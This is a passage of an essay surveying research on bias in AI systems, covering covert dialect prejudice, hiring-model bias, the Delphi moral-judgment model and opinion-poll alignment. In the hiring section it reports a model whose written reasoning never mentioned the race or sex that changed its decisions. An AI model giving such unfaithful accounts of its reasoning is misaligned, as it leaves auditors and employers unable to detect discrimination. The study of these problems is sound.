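Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found associations that few Americans would now admit to, unlike job stereotypes, which resemble beliefs people hold openly. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same speaker in two dialects and judge what the speaker is like. They gave a language model a tweet in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the same tweet in standard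 American English. The prompts, which never mentioned race, had the model complete a sentence like "a person who says this tends to be".

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They compared the adjectives the models associated with the dialect with those that Americans had chosen for Black people in surveys going back to 1933. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the strongest associations included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Overall, the models' associations were closest to those in the 1933 survey, but even more negative. But when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, most of the models gave more positive associations than any of the surveys.

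The dialect also affected decisions. When the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based on a single piece of text, they convicted 68.7% of the time if it was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. The tests were artificial, since courts don't decide murder cases based on a single tweet. But the researchers checked whether any unusual English would have the same effect, and neither Appalachian English nor text full of errors could explain the results.

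The mirror defense can partly account for this. Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to web text, which includes mocking imitations of how Black people speak, and they compare the gap between the models' open and hidden attitudes with the same gap in American society. The study doesn't quite show that models exaggerate human bias, though Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do. The surveys recorded what people were willing to say about Black Americans when asked, while the models reacted to dialect with no mention of race. People tested in the same indirect way might show just as much prejudice.

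The mirror defense is harder to apply to what happened after pretraining. The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using human ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the adjectives the model openly applied to African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the adjectives it associated with the dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. The common datasets for such training contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. OpenAI had changed what its model said about Black people while hardly changing how it judged them, so the model no longer reflected the web as OpenAI had found it.

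Larger models also processed the dialect better, but their outputs were more prejudiced against its speakers. A developer who tested only for open racism would have seen steady improvement.

### Biases about groups that don't exist

If all bias came from text, a model could have no bias about a group that nobody has ever written about. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a game that psychologists designed for people. The player advises the mayor of an imaginary city on hiring. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and tries to get as many successes as possible. The player doesn't know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

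People who play this game soon start to sort the groups. If a Tufa does well as a doctor, they hire more Tufas as doctors and don't find out how members of other groups would have done. Afterward they describe some groups as more competent or more trustworthy than others.

To measure the sorting, the researchers divided the jobs into four types, such as jobs that require both competence and warmth. A group scores 0 if its members are spread evenly over the four types and 2 if they all end up in one.

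| Player | Average sorting score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading language models | 1.39 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice doesn't score 0 because 40 hires are too few to come out exactly even. The models sorted the groups far more than people did, and within each model family the newer and larger models did it more.

For most models, the pattern of which groups got which jobs changed from one game to the next about as much as it did for people. This suggests that the pattern came from chance in the early rounds. If the models had associated the names with particular jobs, such as "Weki" with janitor, they should have given the same groups the same jobs in every game. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered without reasoning first. Its choices varied much less between games, and it also had one of the highest sorting scores, so something about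 the names or their order may have influenced it.

The models' choices were also reasonable under their instructions, which rewarded successful hires and put no value on giving each group a chance. When everyone succeeds 90% of the time, a player who always hires Tufas as doctors does exactly as well as one who tries everybody. Cutting the success rate to 10% made the models try more applicants, but most still sorted groups into jobs more than chance would. Telling the models to value diversity as well as successful hires reduced the sorting most reliably.

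People also stick with what works, and models may have learned the habit from human writing, as a defender might argue. But the resulting prejudice against the Weki isn't in any text, and cleaning the training data wouldn't remove it. The person who wrote the instructions could have prevented most of it.

Models can also copy a bias from writing that warns against it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied economic choices rather than social groups. They told GPT-4o and Qwen what other people had chosen in situations where those choices plainly revealed nothing about what the people preferred. The models followed the crowd anyway. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about human biases may become self-fulfilling for models trained on them. Such a model would reproduce the behavior described in its training text without understanding why it was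 described.

### Hiring models that favor Black and female applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that language models preferred applicants with Black names to those with white names. A model that reflected employers' habits would be expected to prefer white names, as the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment did. Karvonen and Marks took real résumés from the technology industry, changed only the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and had models decide whom to interview. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested.

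When a bare prompt told the models not to discriminate, applicants' race and sex made almost no difference to interview rates. The researchers then kept that instruction and added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black over white applicants and women over men. This held for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several models with downloadable weights.

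The models could also infer race from college affiliation. When the researchers replaced names with membership in a college's alumni group, models favored graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory.

None of this showed in the reasons the models gave. The researchers found 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases, so an employer who audited the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

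Karvonen and Marks suspected that the bias ran this way because of the talk of diversity on Meta's careers page, but the effect remained when they deleted it. Readers offered other explanations in a LessWrong forum discussion of the study, *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*. Some thought that companies had trained their models so hard against the opposite bias that they overcorrected. Others thought that models learn to write like educated people online, who lean left, and pick up their views too. Someone pointed out that the instructions against discrimination might push a model to favor minorities. The study can't rule this out, because every prompt contained such an instruction.

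If models learned the preference from educated people online, a defender could still call it a reflection, though not of how employers behave. If companies overcorrected for bias, the preference came from post-training. Either way, the employer and the developer can't both rely on "the data" as a defense without specifying which data. An applicant who loses an interview because he is white or male has the same complaint as anyone else rejected for their race or sex. US law prohibits racial discrimination in hiring, whichever race it disfavors.

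The results also complicate the claim by Marin-Llobet and colleagues that many of these biases grow with each generation of models. Wu and colleagues support that claim for invented groups, but some of their comparisons set a small older model against a larger new one, which makes it hard to separate the effect of age from that of size. On names, the bias in 2025 had reversed the old human one rather than strengthened it. A model might even favor a Black applicant for his name and mark him down for his dialect, since developers have trained models to be careful about names and mostly overlooked dialect.

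In their commentary, they argue that cleaner data will not be enough, and the evidence supports this. They disclose that Lehr holds shares in Cangrade, a debiasing company, and say that the company didn't fund the work and isn't expected to profit from it.

Karvonen and Marks found a method that worked better than instructions. A model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, and they located the directions in which these lists differ between Black and white applicants and between men and women. While the model read a résumé, they shifted its numbers to the midpoint between the two groups, which left it little information to tell them apart. This usually cut the difference in interview rates to under 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

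This fix requires access to a model's internals, which the developer of a commercial model has but employers who rent it don't. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions, an important part of real screening, so the size of the bias and the effect of the fix may be different in practice.

### People who copy the model

Most companies keep a person in the process to catch the model's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by having 528 people screen résumés for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The résumés were of similar quality, and names and club memberships indicated race. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had set in advance.

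People chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations favored one race, people favored the same race up to 90% of the time. In the moderate version, the researchers copied the degree of bias they had measured in real language models. For well-paid jobs, for example, its recommendations favored white over Black candidates about 84% of the time.

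Some recommendations went against American stereotypes, favoring non-white candidates for well-paid jobs. People followed those as well, so they weren't just accepting advice that agreed with what they already thought.

People who saw severely biased recommendations made decisions that were only slightly less biased than the advice, according to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that participants pushed back when the bias was extreme, which is a generous description. A test of unconscious associations helped somewhat. People who took it before screening were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

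The university announced the study under the headline *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), which reverses the usual metaphor of AI as a mirror of people. If a model learns from people and people then learn from the model, its output becomes part of what the next model learns from. In an article for the Brookings Institution, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers warn of such loops in policing and education as well as hiring.

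A model's faithfulness to its data matters when later models learn from decisions it influenced. Suppose 60% of a firm's past hires were men, a model learns from them, managers follow its advice completely, and the next model learns from the new hires. If each model copies its data exactly, the share of men stays at 60%, even if the applicants change. If each model exaggerates as much as in the surgeon example at a temperature of 0.5, the share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

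The drift would be slower in real firms, which have other sources of data and managers who sometimes disagree with the software. None of these studies followed a bias through the whole loop. Wilson and colleagues measured one step of it, in a single session with imaginary jobs, where participants faced no consequences for choosing the candidates the AI favored. They recorded whom people chose, but not whether their opinions of a group changed. The players in Wu and colleagues' game did form new opinions, based only on their own lopsided hiring. People who hire lopsidedly on a model's advice seem likely to do the same.

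This finding is awkward for the mirror defense, because "It only reflects us" sounds less harmless if the reflection changes us. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on both this study and the word-association study, wants people to think critically about AI's advice, but she told the university, "I don't want to place all the responsibility on people using AI."

### When the generalization is true

Most of the models above are inaccurate, so criticizing them doesn't require a theory of justice. Accurate models are a harder case. Suppose software used by a bank, an employer or a court has correctly learned that members of some group default, quit or reoffend more often. The question is whether it is unfair to count this against a particular member of the group.

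The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the best-known defense of using group averages to judge individuals in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Schauer argues that judging people as individuals also depends on generalizations. An employer who values a degree is relying on what graduates are like on average, and some graduates are bad at the job. Nobody has time to find out everything about everyone. Ignoring a useful predictor can also harm other people, such as passengers whose pilot should have retired. Few people object to some uses of group averages, such as offering routine breast cancer screening to women and not to men.

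Schauer is right that we can't do without generalizations, but a true one may still be irrelevant to the decision being made. An employer wants to know who would be good at a job, and the correlation of 0.90 between word associations and employment concerns only who holds one.

Even a relevant group average may be a poor guide to one person. Suppose 12% of one group and 8% of another quit within a year. An employer who rejects everyone in the first group turns away 88 people who would have stayed for every 12 who would have left. And if the difference exists only because the first group lives farther from the office, an employer who already has the applicants' addresses learns nothing more from their group. Anyone who defends the use of group membership as accurate has to show that it still predicts something after accounting for the rest of the application.

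Women live longer than men on average, so the Los Angeles water and power department once made its female employees pay about 15% more into their pensions. Nobody disputed the statistics, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the department in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart*, because employment discrimination law protects individuals, and many women don't outlive the average man. "Even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason," the court wrote, for disadvantaging someone it doesn't fit. One objection is that men then pay for women's longer retirements. The court replied that in insurance, better risks always pay for worse ones.

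Sandra Mayson's "Bias In, Bias Out" (2019) considers software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. Mayson likens prediction to a mirror because any method, whether a formula or a judge's hunch, projects the past forward, so an unequal past produces unequal predictions. She distinguishes two sources of that inequality. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, arrests are a distorted record of crime, and software that predicts arrests doesn't accurately predict crime. If the rates of a crime really differ by race, any adjustment that removes the disparity will make the software less accurate.

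For the second situation, Mayson proposes changing what the court does with the prediction. Someone likely to miss a hearing could get a reminder and a ride instead of being jailed, so a high score would lead to help. This is a good approach where help is possible, but it does less for hiring, where nine of ten applicants for a single job will still be rejected.

Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar, thinks that an accurate prediction can wrong someone because of what makes it accurate. In the 1990s some American insurers refused to cover battered women or charged them more because they have higher medical costs. The insurers were right about the costs, but the women had already suffered one injustice, and the insurers used its effects as a reason to impose another burden. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. In "Big Data and Compounding Injustice" she argues that it always counts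 against a decision, although other considerations can outweigh it.

Critics can reply that past injustice has touched almost every qualification. If a surgeon is badly trained because good hospitals turned her away, patients still need a better one. Hellman can accept this, because her principle gives a reason that other reasons can outweigh, but the principle alone then settles few cases. Critics can also reply that one insurer who does the decent thing will lose money to its rivals, but that is an argument for a law that binds all insurers.

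The philosophers Rima Basu and Sarah Moss focus on the moment when someone forms a belief, before any decision. A standard example comes from 1995, when the historian John Hope Franklin gave a party at his club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the Black men in the building were staff, so her assumption that he worked there was likely to be right, but most people still feel that she wronged him.

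"The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs" (Basu, 2019) argues that the woman wronged Franklin by what she believed, and not only by what she said. In a society shaped by racism, the evidence may favor some racist beliefs, and Basu holds that following the evidence doesn't excuse them. An obvious objection is that people can't choose their beliefs, and that morality shouldn't demand that they ignore evidence. Basu replies that what we owe each other isn't limited to what we can control at will. Others think this view demands too much. The philosopher Tamar Gendler, who brought Franklin's story into the debate, concluded that people in an unjust society face a real loss, because they must either neglect information about how things are or keep working to suppress the associations it gives them.

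In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Moss offers a way to avoid some of this problem. She proposes that when we form opinions about a person, we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that he may be an exception to the statistics. As long as that possibility remains open, the statistics alone don't give us knowledge about him, not even that he is probably a member of staff. The woman at the club could have known how many of the Black men there were attendants without claiming to know anything about the man in front of her. A skeptic will say that the man probably was a member of staff, given the statistics, and that Moss uses a moral rule to decide a question about evidence.

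Whether or not Moss is right about knowledge, her rule is easy to follow when a wrong guess is avoidable and asking takes little effort. The woman could have looked for a uniform. A chatbot can reply that "she" might be either the doctor or the nurse. Three of the four models Kotek and colleagues tested mostly gave this answer when asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, but they left it out of their first response. Developers can train models to include it from the start.

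## Delphi, a model trained on ordinary people's moral judgments

The models in the last section picked up their associations while learning to predict text, but Delphi's makers set out to copy people's opinions. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, opened Delphi to the public in October 2021. Visitors could type in almost any action and get a moral verdict. "Helping a friend" got "it's good", and "helping a friend spread fake news" got "it's bad".

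If reflecting public opinion can ever excuse a model's output, Delphi should be a good candidate. The excuse works only if Delphi's answers matched people's judgments and a widely shared judgment is some guide to what is right.

### How Delphi learned from crowd workers

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. About 1.5 million of them came from one dataset, Social Chemistry, according to the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, made the judgments. In the datasets that recorded the workers' backgrounds,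 most were white, educated and American.

Programs expanded a smaller set of people's answers into the 1.7 million judgments. A program could reverse the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to make "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and pair that with the answer "no, it is kind". Programs also added context to actions, turned statements into questions and varied the punctuation.

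Delphi could answer in three formats:

1. Free-form. The user describes an action, and Delphi returns a label (good, bad or a matter of personal discretion) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".
2. Yes or no. The user enters a claim such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi agrees or disagrees with it, here with "no, women can".
3. Relative. The user enters two actions, and Delphi picks the more acceptable one. AI2 later removed this format from the website.

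To measure accuracy, the researchers gave Delphi 1,000 situations that were not in its training data and had three crowd workers rate whether each answer was plausible. By majority vote, they judged 92.8% of the answers plausible. GPT-3 scored 60.2% on the same test, or 82.8% when its prompt included examples.

This is a good score for plausibility, but it doesn't measure how closely Delphi matched the spread of opinion. If 55% of people think an action is wrong and 45% think it is fine, "it's wrong" is the answer most likely to be judged plausible, but it doesn't tell the user that 45% disagree.

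The workers were also unrepresentative of humanity as a whole. *Apolitical Intelligence?*, a 2023 audit of Delphi's answers on American political issues, notes criticism that such workers are disproportionately white and young. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi questionnaires designed for people and found fairly consistent liberal Western views in its answers, which ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. The paper called this a "markedly incomplete" description of morality, even for English-speaking North America.

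### Genocide "if it creates jobs"

Visitors soon found answers that hardly anyone would defend. Delphi classed genocide as wrong, but genocide "if it creates jobs" as okay. Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asked about killing one person to save others. Delphi answered that he should do it to save 100 people but not to save 101, The Japan Times (2021) reported. Other answers were racist. The researchers list "black people walking towards you at night" among the queries that Delphi got wrong.

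The mirror defense fails for the first two examples because crowd workers don't hold those views. Jiang and colleagues explain that a phrase that usually accompanies good actions, such as creating jobs, could flip the verdict on a terrible one. Small changes in numbers could also flip a verdict. Delphi's verdict on practicing drums changed from okay at 12:15 pm to rude at 12:30 pm. Delphi learned from people's judgments but extended them in ways those people would have rejected.

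The racist answers are more likely to have a human source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model like Delphi can pick up prejudices its crowd workers share. Delphi might also have learned some prejudices earlier, since its developers built it on a language model that Google had trained on web text.

AI2 added a disclaimer within days, and then a page where visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything, according to Carnegie Council, an organization that works on ethics in international affairs. The researchers took 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and showed them to crowd workers along with Delphi's answers. At least three workers checked each answer and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The researchers then trained a new version, Delphi+, on both the Norm Bank and the corrections.

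To test both versions, they combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences and Delphi+ with 0.7%. For groups defined by wealth or class, the rate fell from 6.1% to 2.0%.

When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the original Delphi disagreed with only 0.2% of the sentences. Some of the apparent bias may therefore have described how the world treats poor people rather than how it ought to treat them.

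The corrections make it harder to blame the public for Delphi's answers. Delphi was trained on crowd workers' judgments, yet crowd workers rejected many of its answers when they saw them. The researchers also decided which queries needed correcting, so Delphi+ reflected their priorities as well as the workers' opinions.

A third version checked Delphi's answers against ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". This version rejected "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi had been neutral about. Jiang and colleagues say that they weren't endorsing Gert's theory by using his rules, and that other rules would work too. But someone has to choose the rules, and that person can't attribute the choice to the people whose judgments Delphi was trained on.

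### Describing people's judgments or telling people what to do

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is descriptive. In their example, "people think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive statement, while "abandoning babies is bad" is prescriptive. By this distinction, Delphi's answers are prescriptive in form, because an answer like "It's bad" doesn't mention what people think.

Critics responded within a month. Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that a system that returns moral verdicts is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be. They expanded the argument in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). By then AI2's website carried the warning "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans." Talat and colleagues thought the warning did not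 change what the researchers had built.

They had three further objections. First, averaging people's answers treats the usual view as correct, even though most people in parts of Europe hold prejudices against the Roma. Second, societies improve their morals through argument, as they did over slavery, and nobody can argue with a verdict given without reasons. Third, the method hides who is responsible. Delphi's answers seem to come from the public, and Talat and colleagues call Delphi "conveniently not a voice of any particular person, organization, or company". This last objection also applies to the mirror defense in general.

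Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the most common answers by country. The social scientists who run it don't endorse those answers or tell anyone to adopt them. Getting from "most people think this" to "everyone should do this" would take a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't make. They oppose using Delphi to make real decisions.

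The comparison is fair to their intentions, but it also shows what was wrong with the website. Survey results include who answered and how many gave each answer. If Delphi had returned "most of our American raters would call this rude", visitors would have known what kind of claim they were reading. Instead, AI2 (2021) promoted it in a newsletter as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes", under the name of an ancient oracle. According to GeekWire, many people outside AI research took it for a future arbiter of right and wrong. Yejin Choi, who led the project, called that response irrational, but AI2's presentation of Delphi encouraged it.

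Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that giving a moral judgment is prescriptive regardless of context. A researcher who uses Delphi to predict how Americans will react to a news story isn't telling anybody how to behave. But Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to guide other systems. In one experiment, a language model generated five ways to continue a story, and a program kept the one that Delphi scored as most morally positive. Delphi's predictions then served as a standard for what the other model should write, so calling them descriptive does little to show that this use wasn't prescriptive.

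The two groups also disagreed about contradictions. Talat and colleagues argued that conflicting judgments are normal in a survey but useless as a basis for a moral system, which must be consistent. Jiang and colleagues answered that only the finished system has to be consistent. Moral philosophers routinely start with conflicting intuitions and then revise them. This is a good reply, though Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts the way philosophers do.

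### When a majority is likely to be right

The dispute over averaging depends on whether agreement is evidence in ethics, as it is on some other questions. Talat and colleagues recall a contest, described by the statistician Francis Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. They think it is a mistake to treat morality the same way. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if there are moral truths, averaging many judgments might approach them, as averaging guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar.

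The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority deserves this kind of trust. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each judge independently picks the right one with probability p. With 1,001 judges, the majority is right if at least 501 of them are:

P(majority right) = sum, for k from 501 to 1,001, of C(1001, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(1001 − k)

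Here C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 1,001. If p is 0.51, about 510.5 judges will be right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1001 × 0.51 × 0.49), or 15.8. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer judges are right, which is roughly 0.63 standard deviations below the average. That happens about 26% of the time, so the majority is right about 74% of the time.

| Judges | Majority right if each judge is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 49% of the time |
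|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

In a large crowd, the majority is almost always right if each member is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and almost always wrong if each is slightly more likely to be wrong. The theorem doesn't establish which kind of crowd one has. Galton could compare the guesses with the ox's actual weight, but there is no such measurement for moral questions. To treat a majority as evidence, one needs some other reason to think that its members tend to be right.

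The theorem also assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently, but people who grew up with the same prejudice don't. Suppose that 1,001 people answer 100 moral questions. On 70 of the questions, each person has a 60% chance of being right. On the other 30, a shared prejudice lowers that chance to 40%. Within each type of question, people still err independently.

Over all 100 questions, a person is right 54% of the time. The majority will be right on practically all of the first 70 questions and wrong on practically all of the 30 that prejudice affects, for a total of about 70%. Putting 54% into the formula would give more than 99%. A person picked at random would get about 12 of those 30 right, so the crowd does much worse on them than a single member. Adding more people with the same upbringing wouldn't help.

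This is a serious problem for Delphi, because its workers had similar backgrounds. Recruiting a more varied group would help if the newcomers made different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues point to research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between the moral systems of different societies. Such agreement is better evidence than agreement among Americans on Mechanical Turk, since people with different upbringings are less likely to share the same local prejudice. Even so, many societies that had little contact with one another accepted slavery. Their agreement is weak evidence that slavery was right, because free people in all of them benefited from it and the opinions of the enslaved didn't count.

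### Whose opinion would settle a moral question

Jiang and colleagues say they can avoid the old dispute about whether moral truths exist, because their method is useful either way. That may be so, but the meaning of its results depends on whether such truths exist.

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. They treat public opinion as at most evidence of what is right, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable and independent the judges are. A realist can trust a consensus that cruelty is wrong and still think that most Europeans of some past century were mistaken about slavery.

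Cultural relativists believe that actions are right or wrong only relative to a community's moral code. Some think the community's opinion settles whether an action is right. On that view, Delphi would be a moral authority of sorts, but someone would first have to decide which community counts, such as Mechanical Turk workers, all Americans, or the user's town or church. When Delphi was asked about eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean, its output was "it's normal". Relativists especially should object to that answer, since it applied one community's standards to another.

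Another of Delphi's answers was that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee. Talat and colleagues object that this is a religious rule, not a moral judgment, but a relativist could accept the answer as correct for Mormons who follow the rule.

The usual objection to this kind of relativism is that it makes reformers wrong by definition. If the majority's opinion settles what is right, someone who opposed slavery in a society that approved of it was mistaken until enough people agreed. Relativists can answer that a community's code is more than its members' current opinions, and that a reformer may appeal to principles the community already accepts. This answer is reasonable, but it means that a poll of opinions no longer settles what is right.

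Relativism is most convincing about manners. Whether it is rude to talk loudly in a library or mow the lawn at midnight depends largely on what people there mind. For such questions, an accurate report of local opinion comes close to being the right answer, so the mirror defense works well. The Norm Bank contains many judgments about manners because its makers doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between morality and convention. But genocide is not a question of manners wherever that line lies, and Delphi gave the same kind of short verdict on both, so users could not tell how much weight to give each one.

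Other philosophers, called constructivists, think moral truths are what people would arrive at by working out the implications of their own values. They treat moral opinions as a starting point that people still have to examine and correct, not as the final answer or as evidence of independent moral truths.

### Rawls's filter

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of a method that the American philosopher John Rawls proposed in his 1951 paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics". Rawls wanted to collect people's judgments about particular cases and find principles that would explain them, but he didn't want to count everybody's opinion about everything.

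Rawls would accept judgments only from competent judges, meaning people who are reasonably intelligent and informed, open to reasons, aware of their own biases, and able to imagine what matters to others. Even their judgments would count only if they had nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, had looked into the facts of a real case and heard both sides, and felt sure of the result. Rawls called these considered judgments. He avoided defining competence by what people believe, because then one could get any result by choosing judges who already agreed with it.

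The Norm Bank meets some of these conditions. For instance, a worker who judges a stranger's quarrel has nothing to gain from it. But most entries describe a situation in a sentence or less, and the worker couldn't ask questions or hear the other side. These limits can change the verdict. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it.

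In terms of Condorcet's theorem, Rawls's filter should make each judge more likely to be right and remove errors from haste, ignorance or self-interest. It won't remove a prejudice that survives careful thought. Plenty of educated people thought carefully about slavery and defended it. Whoever applies the filter may also judge people unlike themselves incompetent.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described a further step called reflective equilibrium. People compare their considered judgments with general principles and revise whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. For example, they might give up a popular belief that conflicts with a principle of equality. Jiang and colleagues accept this account and say that Delphi supplies only the judgments. They rely on Rawls, and by his standard even a faithful copy of public opinion would be incomplete.

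### Chatbots and the bias toward doing nothing

People can now ask moral questions of general-purpose chatbots, which companies don't present as copies of public opinion. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models' choices with people's by giving 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. An earlier draft, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which companies have since replaced.

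Some of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and in these the models were more altruistic than the people. Others set a moral rule against the best overall outcome, and in these the models usually endorsed inaction. People also tend to prefer doing nothing even when acting would do more good, which is called omission bias, but the models showed this bias more strongly.

In a second study, Cheung and colleagues found a bias that people didn't have. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", however the researchers phrased the question. Suppose an employee has discovered a fraud. A model with this bias leans toward telling her to keep quiet if she asks "Should I report it?" and toward telling her to report it if she asks "Should I keep quiet?"

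Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without post-training, and concluded that the biases probably come from that stage. If so, a developer can't blame public opinion for them. Models may well learn the preference for inaction from text written by people, but companies seem to have strengthened it. The people tested didn't share the models' habit of answering "no".

The models were also more altruistic than the public, and few users would want a company to correct that. A difference from public opinion is a fault only if the model's answer is worse than the public's.

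Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told PsyPost, "Do not uncritically rely on advice from large language models." Condorcet's theorem gives another reason for caution. If 1,001 people ask the same model about a dilemma and all follow its advice, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one opinion, because they will be right or wrong together.

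## Matching a model's answers to opinion polls

Delphi gave one verdict per question, so its users couldn't see how divided people were. Opinion polls record such divisions, and since 2023 researchers have used them to check whose views a language model's answers resemble. Comparing answers with polls is the most direct way to test a defender's claim that a chatbot only reflects public opinion. Whether a chatbot should match the public is a separate question that depends on what the user is asking for.

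### Scoring models against Pew surveys

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. The topics included guns, health and personal relationships. Thousands of people had answered each survey, and the researchers could use Pew's records to separate out the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

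They gave the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and another company, AI21 Labs. For each question, they read off the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the rest to add up to one. Then they compared the result with the public's answers:

score = 1 − distance ÷ (N − 1)

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. With N possible answers, the longest move is N − 1 steps, so dividing the distance by N − 1 keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model's overall score is its average over all the questions.

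Suppose 60% of the public answers yes and 40% answers no, while a model assigns a probability of 99% to yes and 1% to no. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving 39% of the answers by one step. With two possible answers, N − 1 is 1, so the score is 1 − 0.39, or 0.61.

When a question has more than two ordered answers, the score depends on how far apart the model's and the respondents' answers are on the scale. If every respondent chose "a great deal" from four answers that run down to "not at all", a model that always chose the second, "a fair amount", would score 0.67, and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0. A measure that ignored the order would rate both models equally bad.

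A high score, however, is weak evidence that a model has learned what people think. On the 60/40 question, a model that answers yes only 21% of the time also gets 0.61, although it usually takes the minority's side. A model that picks at random gets 0.90. This may explain why ada, one of the smallest models in the study, matched every income and political group better than the other eight models did. Its answers were probably just more spread out.

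### What post-training did to the match

None of the models matched the American public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

OpenAI's models post-trained on human ratings did worse than its models without that training. Here are the scores of davinci, which did not have it, and text-davinci-003, a newer model that did.

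| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

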